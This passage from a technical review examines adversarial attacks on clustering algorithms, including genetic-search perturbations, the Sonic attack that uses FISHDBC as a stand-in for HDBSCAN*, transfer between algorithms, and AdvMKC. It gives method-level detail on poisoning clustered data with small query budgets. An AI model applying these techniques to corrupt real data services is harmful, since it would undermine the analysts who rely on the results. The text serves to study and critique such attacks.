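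In exchange, the attacker gives up every perturbation that moves any feature the other way. This halves the range of each entry, and Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the best remaining perturbation may be worse than the best one overall. This happens in the earlier six-point example, with items at 0, 0, 4, 5, 10 and 10. If the attacker can move the item at 4 by up to 16, no position on the way up to 20 brings AMI below 0.09. Moving it down to −12, which the shortcut rules out, makes k-means isolate it and merge the other five, and AMI falls to −0.09, slightly worse than chance. Losing that option may not matter much to an attacker who fears detection, since an item at −12 is an obvious outlier.

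The shortcut also brings back an assumption about the shape of the clusters. Cinà presents the attack as working on clustering algorithms in general, unlike the 2019 attacks, which assume that a flat surface can separate the two clusters. The basic search is that general, but the shortcut relies on centroids, which describe clusters with complicated shapes poorly. For example, DBSCAN and spectral clustering can separate a small ring of points from a larger ring around it, but the two rings have almost the same centroid. The signs would then depend on sampling noise, and the points nearest to the target centroid would not reliably be the ones near the boundary.

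Cinà and colleagues used the shortcut with 110 queries throughout their main experiments. They found that without the shortcut, the search depended more on the settings of the genetic operators. Their results are therefore evidence about the directed search, and provide little evidence about how well the general search would do with the same number of queries.

### What a run costs

Each generation requires one clustering of the full dataset, plus crossover and mutation, which take time proportional to the number of entries. With G generations, the running time is of the order of

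G × (cost of one clustering)

because clustering takes at least as long as reading the data. For k-means with K clusters and t passes over the data, this comes to G × n × d × K × t.

For 1,600 FashionMNIST images, two clusters and, say, 20 passes, one clustering takes about 50 million elementary steps. The whole attack takes about 5.5 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. For hierarchical clustering, computing the pairwise distances takes about a billion steps per query, or 110 billion for the attack. Attacking two victim clusters in turn doubles the attack totals.

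Cinà concludes that the attack may not be feasible against slow clustering algorithms or on large datasets, and calls for either fewer queries or faster approximations of the clustering. Villani and colleagues, who based their own attack on this genetic search, also say the search's main limitation is that it must cluster the whole dataset repeatedly.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

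Rudolph proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* that the textbook genetic algorithm never converges to the best solution, even with unlimited time. It replaces its whole population in each generation, so it repeatedly finds the best solution and loses it again. The algorithm does converge if it also keeps a copy of the best solution found so far.

Cinà and colleagues prove that their search almost surely reaches a global optimum, meaning with probability 1 if it runs forever. They rely on a theorem by Eiben, Aarts and Van Hee (1991), in *Global Convergence of Genetic Algorithms*, which covers both genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. As Cinà and colleagues adapt it, the theorem has five conditions:

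- a chain of mutations can lead from any allowed perturbation to any other;
- any two members of the population can become parents;
- two parents can produce any perturbation within one mutation of either;
- every member has some chance of surviving to the next generation;
- at least one of the best members always survives.

The last two conditions hold because the search never discards anything. The proof has small gaps in the others. Mutation adds at most δ to an entry, so raising an entry from −δ to δ takes two generations, but according to the proof, one mutation can turn any allowed perturbation into any other. The second condition fails as written because one parent is always the newest member, so two older members can never be paired.

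Neither gap affects the conclusion, as a simpler argument shows. Rudolph, in *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation*, points out that mutation alone is enough to guarantee that an algorithm reaches the optimum, and that crossover plays no part in the proof. Here, crossover leaves the newest member unchanged at least 15% of the time, and two mutations in a row can take it to any allowed perturbation. A computer stores only finitely many values, so there is some smallest probability p, greater than zero, that the search hits an optimum within two generations from wherever it is. The probability that it still has not done so after 2k generations is then at most

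(1 − p)ᵏ

which falls to zero as k grows. This argument would still apply if the attacker deleted bad members to save memory, as long as the best and the newest remained.

The theorem also assumes that each perturbation has one fixed score. But k-means++ picks its starting centers at random, so the same perturbation can score differently between runs, and the lowest score the search keeps may come from one lucky run.

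In practice the guarantee means little, because p is so small. The probability that a single mutation changes every entry it can is 0.05 to the power of the number of entries:

| What the attacker controls | Entries | Probability that one mutation changes them all |
|---|---|---|
| Items C and D in the worked example | 4 | 1 in 160,000 |
| One UCI digit | 64 | about 1 in 10⁸³ |
| One FashionMNIST image | 784 | about 1 in 10¹⁰²⁰ |
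| 80 FashionMNIST images | 62,720 | about 1 in 10⁸¹⁶⁰⁰ |

The search can build up changes over many generations, and with 80 images, mutation alters about 3,100 entries each time. But the theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes. Rudolph writes in the earlier paper that knowing an algorithm converges eventually "is not of practical interest" when the search space is finite, because trying every solution would also find the best one. In *Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Eiben and Rudolph treat the speed of convergence as just as important in practice as convergence itself. They say it is usually measured by the number of candidates scored, which for this attack is the number of queries.

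Known results on speed depend heavily on the objective. In an easy case from Rudolph's survey, the score of a string of bits is the number of ones. An algorithm that flips one random bit at a time and keeps improvements needs at most about 6,000 steps on average for 784 bits. In a hard case, the score rises with the number of zeros, but the string of all ones has the highest score. Starting from all zeros, an algorithm that flips each of ten bits with probability 1/10 needs ten billion steps on average. Bounds that hold for any objective are exponential in the size of the problem, and the settings that give the best bounds reduce the algorithm to pure random search.

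The clustering objective does not closely resemble either case. AMI changes only in jumps, so partial progress toward a jump does not improve the score, whereas each additional one does when counting ones. Even the easy case would need many more than 110 steps.

The shortcut weakens the guarantee further. Cinà and colleagues note that the theorem then applies only to perturbations that push every feature towards the target. In the six-point example with a limit of 16, the search would converge to an AMI of 0.09 and never find the move that gives −0.09.

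An attacker doesn't need the optimum, though. In the worked example, half of all perturbations in the reduced set move both items, so a few random draws would almost certainly succeed. If damaging perturbations are similarly common in real data, 110 queries may be plenty. Only experiments can show whether they are that common.

### What the attacker still needs

The attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm, but does need the full data matrix, because every query contains all n rows. The attacker also uses the unaltered rows to estimate the centroids and to choose which points to control. A malware author who sends files to a honeypot doesn't have the other rows and can't submit the whole collection for clustering, so they would have to craft the perturbation on similar data.

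An attacker may not be able to directly set the features in the rows. In one experiment, Cinà and colleagues clustered photographs by features from a neural network and perturbed those features. They then had to reconstruct images that would produce the altered values, which would be hard for an attacker who didn't know the network.

The attacker also needs the cluster assignments of all n items, because the search is guided by AMI over the whole dataset. Suppose the service returned only the assignments of the 80 altered images. If all 80 moved from the victim cluster to the target cluster, they would share one label before the attack and one label after it. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the attacker couldn't tell that the images had moved. Knowing the assignment of one unaltered item in each cluster would reveal the move, but not whether any other items had also changed clusters.

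Finally, the service has to accept 110 versions of the same dataset that differ in only a few rows. An operator who compared incoming datasets could easily spot this pattern. Cinà mentions query monitoring as a defence against a different attack, which submits many inputs designed to waste a neural network's energy, but does not test it against the clustering attack. An attacker who can run the same software privately avoids this problem, but then usually knows which algorithm it uses.

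## What the genetic search achieved with about a hundred queries

In their 2020 experiments, Cinà and colleagues gave the genetic search 110 queries per victim cluster, and it worsened the results of every clustering algorithm they attacked. They ran the algorithms themselves on small samples from three public datasets and always used the shortcut that pushes points towards the target cluster.

### Images, photographs and newsgroup posts

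| | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Victim → target | Ankle boots → shirts | Airplanes, then frogs → cars | Baseball → gun politics |
| Features | 784 pixels | Output of a neural network | 80 numbers derived from the words |
| Share of victim cluster altered | 1% to 60% | 1% to 60% | 1% to 30% |
| Power (largest change allowed) | 0.05 to 1 | 0.01 to 1.5 | 0.001 to 0.3 |
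| Algorithms | Ward, k-means++, spectral | Ward, k-means++, spectral | Two ensembles |

The FashionMNIST sample had 800 images of each garment. For CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues ran each photograph through ResNet50, an image-recognition network, because the algorithms grouped its output better than they grouped the pixels. They weighted each word in a newsgroup post by how often it appears there and how rare it is in other posts, then compressed each post's weights to 80 numbers. They repeated each attack five times and averaged the results.

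The power limits in the three columns are in different units, so they can't be compared. Only the FashionMNIST attack changes something an attacker could edit directly. For CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues reconstructed some photographs by searching for images whose ResNet50 output matched the numbers altered at a power of 0.1, near the bottom of the range. They don't report clustering the reconstructions. They didn't try this for the posts, where someone would have to write a text that produces the right 80 numbers.

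### How the clustering degraded

On FashionMNIST, AMI fell steadily for all three algorithms as the attacker changed more images by larger amounts. It also fell substantially on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues present these results as curves, and it helps to know how low AMI could go if the attack moved only the images it altered. Suppose the original FashionMNIST clusters match the two garments exactly, and every altered boot joins the shirts while all other images stay where they are:

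| Share of boots altered | Images altered | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 80 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 200 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 480 | 0.24 |

An attacker who can alter only a few boot images therefore can't lower the AMI much unless unaltered images also switch clusters. The lowest AMI values on the curves require an attacker who controls a large part of the data, since 60% of the boots is 30% of the whole dataset.

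The strongest perturbations are also hard to interpret as attacks. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, as the limits suggest, a power of 1 lets the attacker turn a black pixel white. The attacker can then make a boot look very much like a shirt, and an algorithm that groups it with the shirts is working correctly. The results at low power are more relevant to security. The lowest limit, 0.05, is about 13 brightness levels out of 255.

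k-means++ held up better than spectral clustering on FashionMNIST, and the gap was wider on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues suggest that an embedding, meaning a new representation of the data such as the one spectral clustering computes, can improve the clusters without making them more robust. They left this for later work. Another possible explanation is that altered images end up between the two clusters and add links across the gap in spectral clustering's graph, much as a bridge does against single linkage.

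Part of the gap may also have existed before the attack. Cinà and colleagues write that the ResNet50 features gave a better initial AMI. This initial score must measure agreement between the clusters and the true classes, because comparing a clustering with itself always gives 1. If the curves use the same comparison, the algorithms did not all start with the same AMI.

Ward's method behaved much like the other two algorithms when all three clustered the same images under the same limits. In the single-point attacks, it had lost far more points than k-means in three cases out of four, but those experiments used different data for each algorithm. Its apparent weakness may have come partly from the data, or may matter less when the attacker alters many points.

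These experiments show that the attack works, but not that the search is necessary. An attacker who knows the two centroids could move every pixel of every controlled image by the full δ towards the target. The search starts with random amounts between 0 and δ, so this simpler attack would initially move each image about twice as far. It would also need only the query that reveals the original clusters. Cinà and colleagues report no comparison with this attack or with random changes of the same size. The search has a clearer purpose when the attacker wants to change as little as possible.

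The tests also had only two or three clusters and at most 1,600 items. Villani and colleagues later ran the same attack against HDBSCAN\* with up to several thousand items, and AMI again fell as the limits rose. Cinà and colleagues did not attack a live service, which might limit the number of queries or clean the data first.

### Why the ensembles gave little protection

An ensemble runs several clusterings and combines them or picks one, so that a single bad run does less harm. Cinà and colleagues attacked two ensembles on the newsgroup posts. One ran k-means 20 times from random starting centres. The other ran spectral clustering once with each of three measures of similarity between posts: the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, correlation, and distance. They didn't test hierarchical clustering on these posts because it performed too poorly.

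Each ensemble kept the clustering with the highest average silhouette. For one item, the silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the item's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the item fits its cluster well.

Both ensembles lost much of their AMI. Spectral clustering seemed to benefit from the ensemble under small perturbations but declined under larger ones, as it had on the images. Cinà and colleagues did not attack the single algorithms on the same posts, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

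The six-point example shows why choosing the best silhouette does not stop this kind of attack. With items at 0, 0, 4, 5, 10 and 10, the normal clusters {0, 0, 4, 5} and {10, 10} have an average silhouette of 0.69, and the alternative {0, 0} and {4, 5, 10, 10} has 0.58. When the attacker moves the item at 4 to 6, the data becomes a mirror image of itself and the scores swap. An ensemble that tries both groupings will then pick the alternative, because the silhouette measures how well the clusters fit the altered data.

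Ensembles do protect against unlucky starting centres. This could even help an attacker, because more consistent results from the service make it less likely that a lucky run will pass for a successful perturbation. Whoever runs the algorithm has to do the extra computation, and 110 queries to the first ensemble take 2,200 runs of k-means.

### The same task as the single-point attack

Cinà and colleagues also tested their search on the task that Chhabra and colleagues had set, in which the attacker alters one point to make others switch clusters. They altered the victim point nearest the target centroid and repeated each attack 20 times. They attacked Ward's method on the digits and k-means++ on the other data. They ran the search with the same power limit as the earlier attack and with half that limit. For the digits, they also ran it with no limit beyond the valid range of pixel values.

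The table gives the number of points that switched, including the altered one. "Clipped" means that Cinà and colleagues took the earlier attack's altered image and replaced any impossible pixel values with the nearest valid ones.

| Data | Single-point attack | Same, clipped | Genetic search, half the limit | Genetic search, same limit | Genetic search, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 → 2 | 2 | 2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
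| MNIST, 4 → 1 | 11 | 9 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| UCI digits, 9 → 8 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| UCI digits, 4 → 1 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Wheat kernels | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | – |
| Hand postures | 5 | – | 5 | 5 | – |

The genetic search did clearly more damage than the earlier attack on only one of the six datasets, the MNIST 3s and 2s. It moved 12 images in every run, even with half the power, while the earlier attack had moved two. The earlier search had 784 pixels to adjust and may have missed a perturbation that was not especially hard to find. The two searches did equally well on the wheat data, which has seven features, and on the hand postures, which have nine.

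The results for the other MNIST pair are closer. At the same power, the genetic search moved 12.0 images on average (standard deviation 4.5), compared with 11 for the earlier attack. At half the power, the genetic search moved 9.1. Cinà and colleagues write that they matched or exceeded the earlier counts even at half power, but for this pair that is true only of the clipped count.

The more consistent difference is in how much the attacker had to change:

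| Data (number of features) | Single-point attack: entries changed, largest change | Genetic search, half the limit | Genetic search, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 → 2 (784) | 413, 146.8 | 151, 73.4 | 30, 145.0 |
| MNIST, 4 → 1 (784) | 152, 159.7 | 117, 79.8 | 75, 159.3 |
| UCI digits, 9 → 8 (64) | 54, 9.44 | 12, 4.7 | 7, 8.12 |
| UCI digits, 4 → 1 (64) | 14, 11.89 | 13, 5.94 | 7, 11.13 |
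| Wheat kernels (7) | 7, 0.30 | 3, 0.10 | 3, 0.21 |
| Hand postures (9) | 9, 20.0 | 1, 5.0 | 1, 7.74 |

For the hand postures, the genetic search moved five points by changing about one coordinate by 5 units, whereas the earlier attack had changed all nine coordinates by up to 20. On the MNIST 3s and 2s, the search changed fewer pixels when it had more power, 151 at half the limit and 30 at the full limit.

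The genetic search does not always produce a perturbation with a smaller Euclidean length than the earlier attack's. At the same limit, its perturbation of the MNIST 4 had an average length of 783, compared with 585 for the earlier attack. Its penalty does not keep the other changes small once one pixel has changed a lot. Whether 75 strongly altered pixels are more suspicious than 152 fainter ones depends on what the defender looks for.

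The comparison doesn't show which search needs fewer queries, because Chhabra and colleagues did not publish their query counts. Cinà and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each dataset, with 150, 20 or 50 generations instead of the usual 110.

### Impossible pixel values

Some of the earlier attack's altered images contained impossible pixel values. An ordinary picture file can't store those values, but a service that accepts a raw table of numbers might still cluster the images.

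Clipping reduced the number of switched images from 24 to 21 for the UCI 4s and from 11 to 9 for the MNIST 4s. For the UCI 4s, three of the 14 changed pixels returned to their original values, probably because they were already as dark or as bright as possible. Clipping didn't change the measurements for the altered UCI 9, so its pixels were probably already valid. Clipping changed the altered MNIST 3, but it still switched two images.

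The objection is fair, but it accounts for only two or three images in the two cases where clipping made a difference. Clipping an image afterwards is also harsher than searching within the valid range. Chhabra and colleagues could have also restricted their search to that range, and it might then have found a better valid image than the clipped one.

Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the two attacks had different aims. Chhabra and colleagues wanted the altered point to pass a test for outliers, while the genetic search minimises the number and size of the changes. Cinà and colleagues do not report how their images score on that test. An image with few changed pixels could still fail it, because an image's score is that of its most unusual pixel.

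### Settings, convergence and data the attacker has not seen

Cinà and colleagues varied the mutation rate and the zero-mutation rate on both MNIST pairs. Mutating more entries increased the number of changed pixels, and resetting more entries to zero reduces it. The number of images that switched clusters stayed the same over a wide range of low rates, and the same settings worked for both pairs. An attacker therefore probably doesn't need much tuning, although both tests used handwritten digits and Ward's method. Any tuning on the real service would require more queries.

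Cinà and colleagues tested convergence on FashionMNIST by altering a quarter of the boots with a power of 0.2 and gradually raising the number of generations. The objective levelled off after relatively few queries, though more slowly for k-means++ than for spectral clustering. They think the difference comes from how spectral clustering represents the data. The plateau is good evidence that further queries would have gained little at these settings, but weaker evidence that the search had found the best perturbation, because an objective that changes in jumps can also level off far from the optimum. For example, if all 200 altered boots had already switched clusters, only spill-over could have brought AMI below about 0.55.

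AMI, ARI and the Frobenius distance gave similar results on FashionMNIST, as one would expect with two equal clusters and boots moving only towards the shirts. Each additional boot that switches clusters lowers AMI and ARI and raises the Frobenius distance, as long as fewer than half of the 1,600 images have moved. The attacker controls at most 480 images, so if few others switch, all three measures rank the candidates in the same order. They might disagree more often with several clusters of different sizes.

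In the test with a surrogate dataset, a separate sample of boots and shirts, the attacker can't see the target's data but can still query its algorithm. This would fit a public clustering service that keeps its customers' data private but accepts submissions from anyone. Cinà wrote in the 2023 thesis that attacks with limited knowledge are a more practical scenario than attacks with perfect knowledge, but that researchers had still done too little work on them.

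### Fooling classifiers with the same images

For the transfer test with images altered to fool k-means++, Cinà and colleagues trained the five classifiers on the 60,000 FashionMNIST training images, which cover ten kinds of garment. On unaltered test images, the classifiers had these accuracies:

| Classifier | All ten classes | Boots and shirts only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.846 | 0.753 |
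| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.882 | 0.803 |
| Random forest, 10 trees | 0.856 | 0.739 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 0.875 | 0.769 |
| Neural network | 0.915 | 0.866 |

A support vector machine separates classes with the widest possible margin, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. All five classifiers were less accurate on the two chosen classes than overall, probably because shirts look like the T-shirts, pullovers and coats in the collection. Before the attack, they already misclassified between 13% and 26% of the images in these two classes.

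Accuracy fell as the perturbations grew, and the support vector machine with a curved boundary seemed more sensitive to the noise than the neural network. Cinà and colleagues call this the first study of whether perturbations transfer from clustering to supervised models, and conclude that they clearly do.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. Cinà and colleagues measured accuracy after the attack on the altered images only. If those were all boots, as in the main experiments, the right comparison would be accuracy on unaltered boots, which the table does not give separately. A wrong label also does not mean that the classifier took a boot for a shirt, since it could have chosen any of the nine other classes. Random noise of the same size might have lowered accuracy too, but they do not report testing it.

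Some transfer is unsurprising because the shortcut shifts each pixel toward the average shirt. This makes a boot more similar to a shirt for any model that relies on pixel brightness, whether or not the model was trained with labels.

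## Cutting the cost with a faster stand-in algorithm

The genetic search has to cluster the whole dataset again for every candidate. This is especially slow with density-based algorithms such as HDBSCAN\*, whose running time grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of items. But if an attacker alters 40 images out of 4,000, 98% of the distances between images stay the same. Sonic (Villani and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal version January 2026) does the unchanging part of the work once and reuses the result.

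Sonic assumes that the attacker knows the target algorithm's internals. Villani and colleagues call it a black-box attack because the search uses only cluster assignments, but those assignments come from an algorithm the attacker chose because it resembles the target. The attack works against an unknown algorithm only if the perturbation transfers to it.

### A tree that accepts new points

HDBSCAN\* first finds each item's core distance, the distance to its minPts-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces the distance d(a, b) between two items by their reachability distance:

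max{ d(a, b), core distance of a, core distance of b }

This pushes items in sparse regions further from everything else. The algorithm then builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. It removes the links from longest to shortest and records a split whenever both resulting pieces are large enough. Finally, it selects the clusters from these splits that persist over the widest range of densities.

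The stand-in is FISHDBC (Dell'Amico, 2019), an approximate version of HDBSCAN\* designed for data that arrives over time. It keeps the tree and updates it when a new item comes in. A link left out of the old tree will never be needed when more items arrive, so the algorithm only has to consider the old tree's links and the new item's distances.

Suppose the attacker controls the item at 4 in the example with six items at 0, 0, 4, 5, 10 and 10, and minPts is 1, which makes the method equivalent to single linkage. The tree for the other five items has four links, of lengths 0, 5, 5 and 0. To test the controlled item at 7.5, the attacker computes its distances to the other five items and builds a new tree from these five links and the four saved ones, instead of from all 15. The longest link in the new tree runs from 0 to 5, and cutting it gives {0, 0} and {5, 7.5, 10, 10}. To test another position,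 the attacker reuses the four saved links and computes only five new distances.

FISHDBC also skips many of the new distances. It places items in a layered graph built for finding near neighbours, and computes only the distances that the search through this graph requires. Dell'Amico proved that the result is a valid HDBSCAN\* clustering of the same data with every skipped distance set to infinity. A setting called ef controls how thoroughly the graph search runs. If the search needs few distances, as it did in most of Dell'Amico's tests, adding l items to a dataset of n takes time of the order of

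l log² n + n log n

The second term covers extracting the clusters from the tree, which is fast. On 10,000 artificial records with 640 features, FISHDBC took 109 seconds to build its tree at ef = 50 and 0.24 seconds to extract the clusters, while HDBSCAN\* took 115 seconds in total. FISHDBC is therefore hardly faster for a single clustering here, and the attacker gains mainly by clustering nearly the same data repeatedly.

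### The search with a saved state

Sonic works as follows:

1. Build the FISHDBC state from the items that the attacker does not control, and save it.
2. Add the controlled items, unaltered, to a copy of that state. The resulting clusters are the reference.
3. For each candidate perturbation, add the altered items to a fresh copy and extract the clusters.
4. Score the candidate by the AMI between these clusters and the reference, plus a penalty.
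5. Produce the next candidate with the genetic operators of Cinà and colleagues, apart from a changed mutation step, and return to step 3.

The fresh copy matters because FISHDBC's published procedure can add items but not remove them. Adding an item can only shorten core distances, so the tree is simple to update, but removing one could lengthen them.

The penalty is λ times the number of changed entries, so it no longer includes the size of the largest change. Villani and colleagues set λ to 0.1. If the penalty used the raw count, changing ten pixels would add a penalty of 1, which would cancel the gain from lowering AMI from 1 to 0, and the search would almost always end up changing nothing. The damage they report suggests that their code scales the count, for example by dividing it by the number of entries.

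Sonic's mutation step pushes an altered point towards the nearest sample in the clusters under attack, without using centroids. This is presumably the nearest sample outside the point's own cluster, since the aim is to merge the clusters. The approach suits attacks on density-based algorithms. If one cluster is a ring inside another, for example, centroids give no useful direction, but the nearest point on the other ring lies straight across the gap. A few points moved that way form a bridge, like those Biggio and colleagues built against single linkage.

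### How noise points affect the score

Sonic gives every noise point its own label. Dell'Amico, who also co-wrote Sonic, had warned in the FISHDBC paper that this could cause problems, because AMI is biased against clusterings with many small clusters. The FISHDBC paper instead reports two scores, one that ignores noise points and one that puts them all in a single extra cluster.

How the score treats noise makes a large difference. Suppose 2,000 items form two equal clusters, and an attack turns 100 items from each into noise but leaves the rest in their original clusters. The AMI is 1 if the score excludes noise, 0.66 if all the noise points share one label, and 0.44 if each has its own. A low score for Sonic can therefore mean that the clusters merged, or only that a modest share of the items became noise. Either outcome harms the service, but an analyst would notice hundreds of unassigned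 items sooner than two merged groups.

### Agreement with the slow attack

Villani and colleagues compared Sonic with SlowP, their name for the earlier genetic search run directly on HDBSCAN\*. Three tests used pairs of image classes: handwritten 0s and 4s from MNIST, dresses and ankle boots from FashionMNIST, and cars and frogs from CIFAR-10. The fourth used about 2,300 newsgroup posts on four topics. They chose the image pairs that clustered best and kept only the images closest to the two centroids, so these image datasets are tidier than most.

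On each dataset except CIFAR-10, they tried 20 values for the share of altered items, from 1% to 20%, and 12 values for the power, from 0.05 to 0.6. They made each perturbation with FISHDBC and measured the damage to HDBSCAN\*. The trend lines for the two attacks nearly coincide on all four datasets and move closer together as ef rises. The two attacks' results also correlate, but this is weaker evidence, because any two attacks that do more damage with a larger budget would correlate.

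FISHDBC may not imitate HDBSCAN\* this well on other data. In Dell'Amico's test on handwritten 0s and 7s, FISHDBC found two clusters and HDBSCAN\* found 11. On fingerprints of 15,402 program files, made with the tool sdhash, FISHDBC at ef = 20 assigned 6,905 files to clusters and HDBSCAN\* assigned 13,184. An attacker who relied on FISHDBC there would often be wrong about which files HDBSCAN\* treats as noise.

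The preprint by Villani and colleagues says that the number of altered items is the part of the budget that matters more on MNIST and FashionMNIST, while the journal version says it is the power. The preprint is probably right, because both versions then say that altering many images slightly works better than altering a few strongly.

### How much time the attacker saves

| Data | Speed-up with 1% altered | Speed-up with 10% altered |
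|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,000 images | 27 times | 8 to 10 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 84 times | 22 times |

These figures are for ef = 50. A lower setting is faster but less accurate. Sonic slows down as the attacker alters more items, while SlowP takes the same time regardless.

For small attacks, the speed-ups suggest that the time an update takes depends mostly on something other than the number of altered items, although Villani and colleagues write that this number is the dominant factor. On MNIST, Sonic needs about 3.7% of SlowP's time when 1% of the images change and about 11% when 10% do. If the time rises linearly, Sonic has a fixed running time of nearly 3% of SlowP's total, which would include building the first state, copying it and extracting the clusters. Sonic would then be only about 35 times faster than SlowP even when an attacker alters a single image.

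On artificial data, Sonic's running time stayed nearly constant as the number of features rose from 100 to 2,000, while SlowP's grew considerably. HDBSCAN\* normally uses an index to avoid computing every distance, but such indexes lose their effectiveness in high dimensions. Sonic was no faster, and sometimes slower, with fewer than about 200 features or 500 items.

The largest dataset in these timing tests had 5,000 items. Dell'Amico has run FISHDBC on more than two million electricity readings, which suggests that attacks on much larger datasets may be feasible, but Villani and colleagues did not try one. Sonic also needs an incremental algorithm that resembles the target, and many clustering methods have no such counterpart.

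### Which perturbations transfer

To test transfer, Villani and colleagues set FISHDBC to imitate HDBSCAN\*, single linkage, and DBSCAN\* (a version of DBSCAN that treats border points as noise) in turn. They then ran six algorithms on the altered data. The table covers the perturbations made when FISHDBC imitated HDBSCAN\*, which transferred best overall. The first number in each cell is the AMI after the transferred attack. The second, calculated from the published differences, is the AMI after SlowP attacked that algorithm directly.

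| Target | MNIST, small budget | MNIST, large budget | Newsgroups, small budget | Newsgroups, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| DBSCAN\* | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.22 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.22 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
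| Average linkage | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Ward | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.58 |

The small budget allows a power of 0.2 on 1% of the MNIST images or 5% of the posts. The large one allows a power of 0.5 on 10% of either. (The journal version mislabels the MNIST results as newsgroup results.)

On MNIST with the small budget, the attack nearly destroys the HDBSCAN\* clusters but leaves those of complete linkage, average linkage and Ward's method almost unchanged. Suppose the original clusters held 2,000 images each and only the 40 altered images could switch clusters. If all 40 switched, AMI would be 0.93, so a score of 1.00 means that at most one did. The direct attacks on complete linkage and Ward's method left AMI at 0.98, so only about ten images switched. The budget was therefore too small to do much to these algorithms, even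 without the difficulty of transfer.

With the large budget, AMI would be 0.61 if all 400 altered images switched clusters and no others did. The direct attacks came close to that, and the transferred attack reached 0.69, which corresponds to about 285 images switching. The altered images may therefore account for all the damage to these three algorithms. HDBSCAN\* loses far more because a bridge can join two whole clusters. It also never returns one cluster containing everything, so after such a merger it has to return smaller groups, noise or both.

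Transfer fails more clearly on the newsgroup data. A direct attack with the large budget lowers the AMI of Ward's method to 0.58, but the transferred attack lowers it only to 0.93. Ward's method is therefore vulnerable on this data, but not to perturbations designed for HDBSCAN\*. For complete linkage, the transferred attack does more damage than the direct one, so the direct search evidently did not find the best perturbation in its 110 steps.

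### The scores that never change

DBSCAN\* and single linkage score near zero on MNIST and about 0.2 on the newsgroup posts, whatever the budget and whichever algorithm FISHDBC imitated. Villani and colleagues count this as successful transfer. But the two algorithms might be so fragile that even the smallest attack does all the damage possible, and single linkage's clusters did break apart easily in Biggio and colleagues' experiments.

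The newsgroup scores make this hard to believe. An attack that merged two of four equal clusters would leave an AMI of 0.75, and one that merged three would leave 0.41. A score of 0.2 is lower than either, even though the attacker altered only baseball posts and pushed them towards one other topic.

The algorithms may instead have produced poor clusters before the attack. Single linkage often isolates one outlier and puts everything else in one cluster. If a small change makes it isolate a different outlier, AMI falls from 1 to about 0, even though only two items have changed cluster. Villani and colleagues write that all the standard settings gave good clusters on the original data, but they publish scores only for HDBSCAN\* and FISHDBC. Without the scores for DBSCAN\* and single linkage, or a test with random changes of the same size, these two rows are not good evidence that the attack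 transfers.

A poor starting point would also explain why imitations of DBSCAN\* and single linkage produced weak attacks on the posts. Perturbations from either left HDBSCAN\* at 0.96 with both budgets. If the first small change had already minimized the imitation's AMI, the search could improve its score only by undoing changes to reduce the penalty.

### Why the 2019 experiment found 100% transfer

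Chhabra and colleagues studied transfer between clustering algorithms in 2019 and found that every altered image fooled every algorithm, although Villani and colleagues say that they are the first to study it. Both studies tested complete linkage and Ward's method, with opposite results at Sonic's small budget.

The budgets differ most. Sonic's limits suggest that its pixels run from 0 to 1. If so, each pixel can change by up to a fifth of its range under the small budget and up to half under the large one, compared with 2.5 times the range in 2019.

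The algorithms also differ. All four in the 2019 study tend to form compact groups, so an image moved far enough towards the other group will usually switch under all of them. Sonic's perturbations are designed for algorithms that follow chains of neighbours. A point in the gap between two clusters can merge them under HDBSCAN\*, but under Ward's method it joins one of them.

Finally, the 2019 study counted only whether the altered image changed its label, whereas AMI measures the whole clustering. If all 40 altered MNIST images had switched, the success rate would be 100%, but AMI would still be 0.93. This difference cannot explain Sonic's AMI scores of 1.00, which mean that almost no altered image switched. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can therefore rely on transfer only with large changes or a good guess about the type of algorithm. Nobody appears to have tested both groups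 of algorithms as source and target under the same limits.

### Learning the stand-in from the target

An attacker can train a stand-in instead of using an incremental algorithm. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Kernel Clustering*. Multi-kernel methods combine several measures of similarity and must relearn how to represent the data after every change. The attack, AdvMKC, trains one neural network to propose perturbations and another, the "clusterer", to predict how much damage each will do. The attacker still queries the real method to train the clusterer, but needs fewer full clusterings.

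AdvMKC requires more output from the target than attacks that use only cluster assignments, though it doesn't require access to the target's internals. The attacker observes the numerical representation from which k-means produces the final clusters, and can then measure damage by the average similarity between items that shared a cluster before the attack. This measure is smoother because it can change before any item switches cluster.

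Yu and colleagues tested AdvMKC on seven datasets and 11 clustering methods, four of them designed to resist noise. The damage varied widely. One method's NMI fell from 0.40 to 0.29 on a protein dataset, while another method's NMI rose from 0.625 to 0.630 on a different dataset.

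## Deep clustering models and the Face++ service

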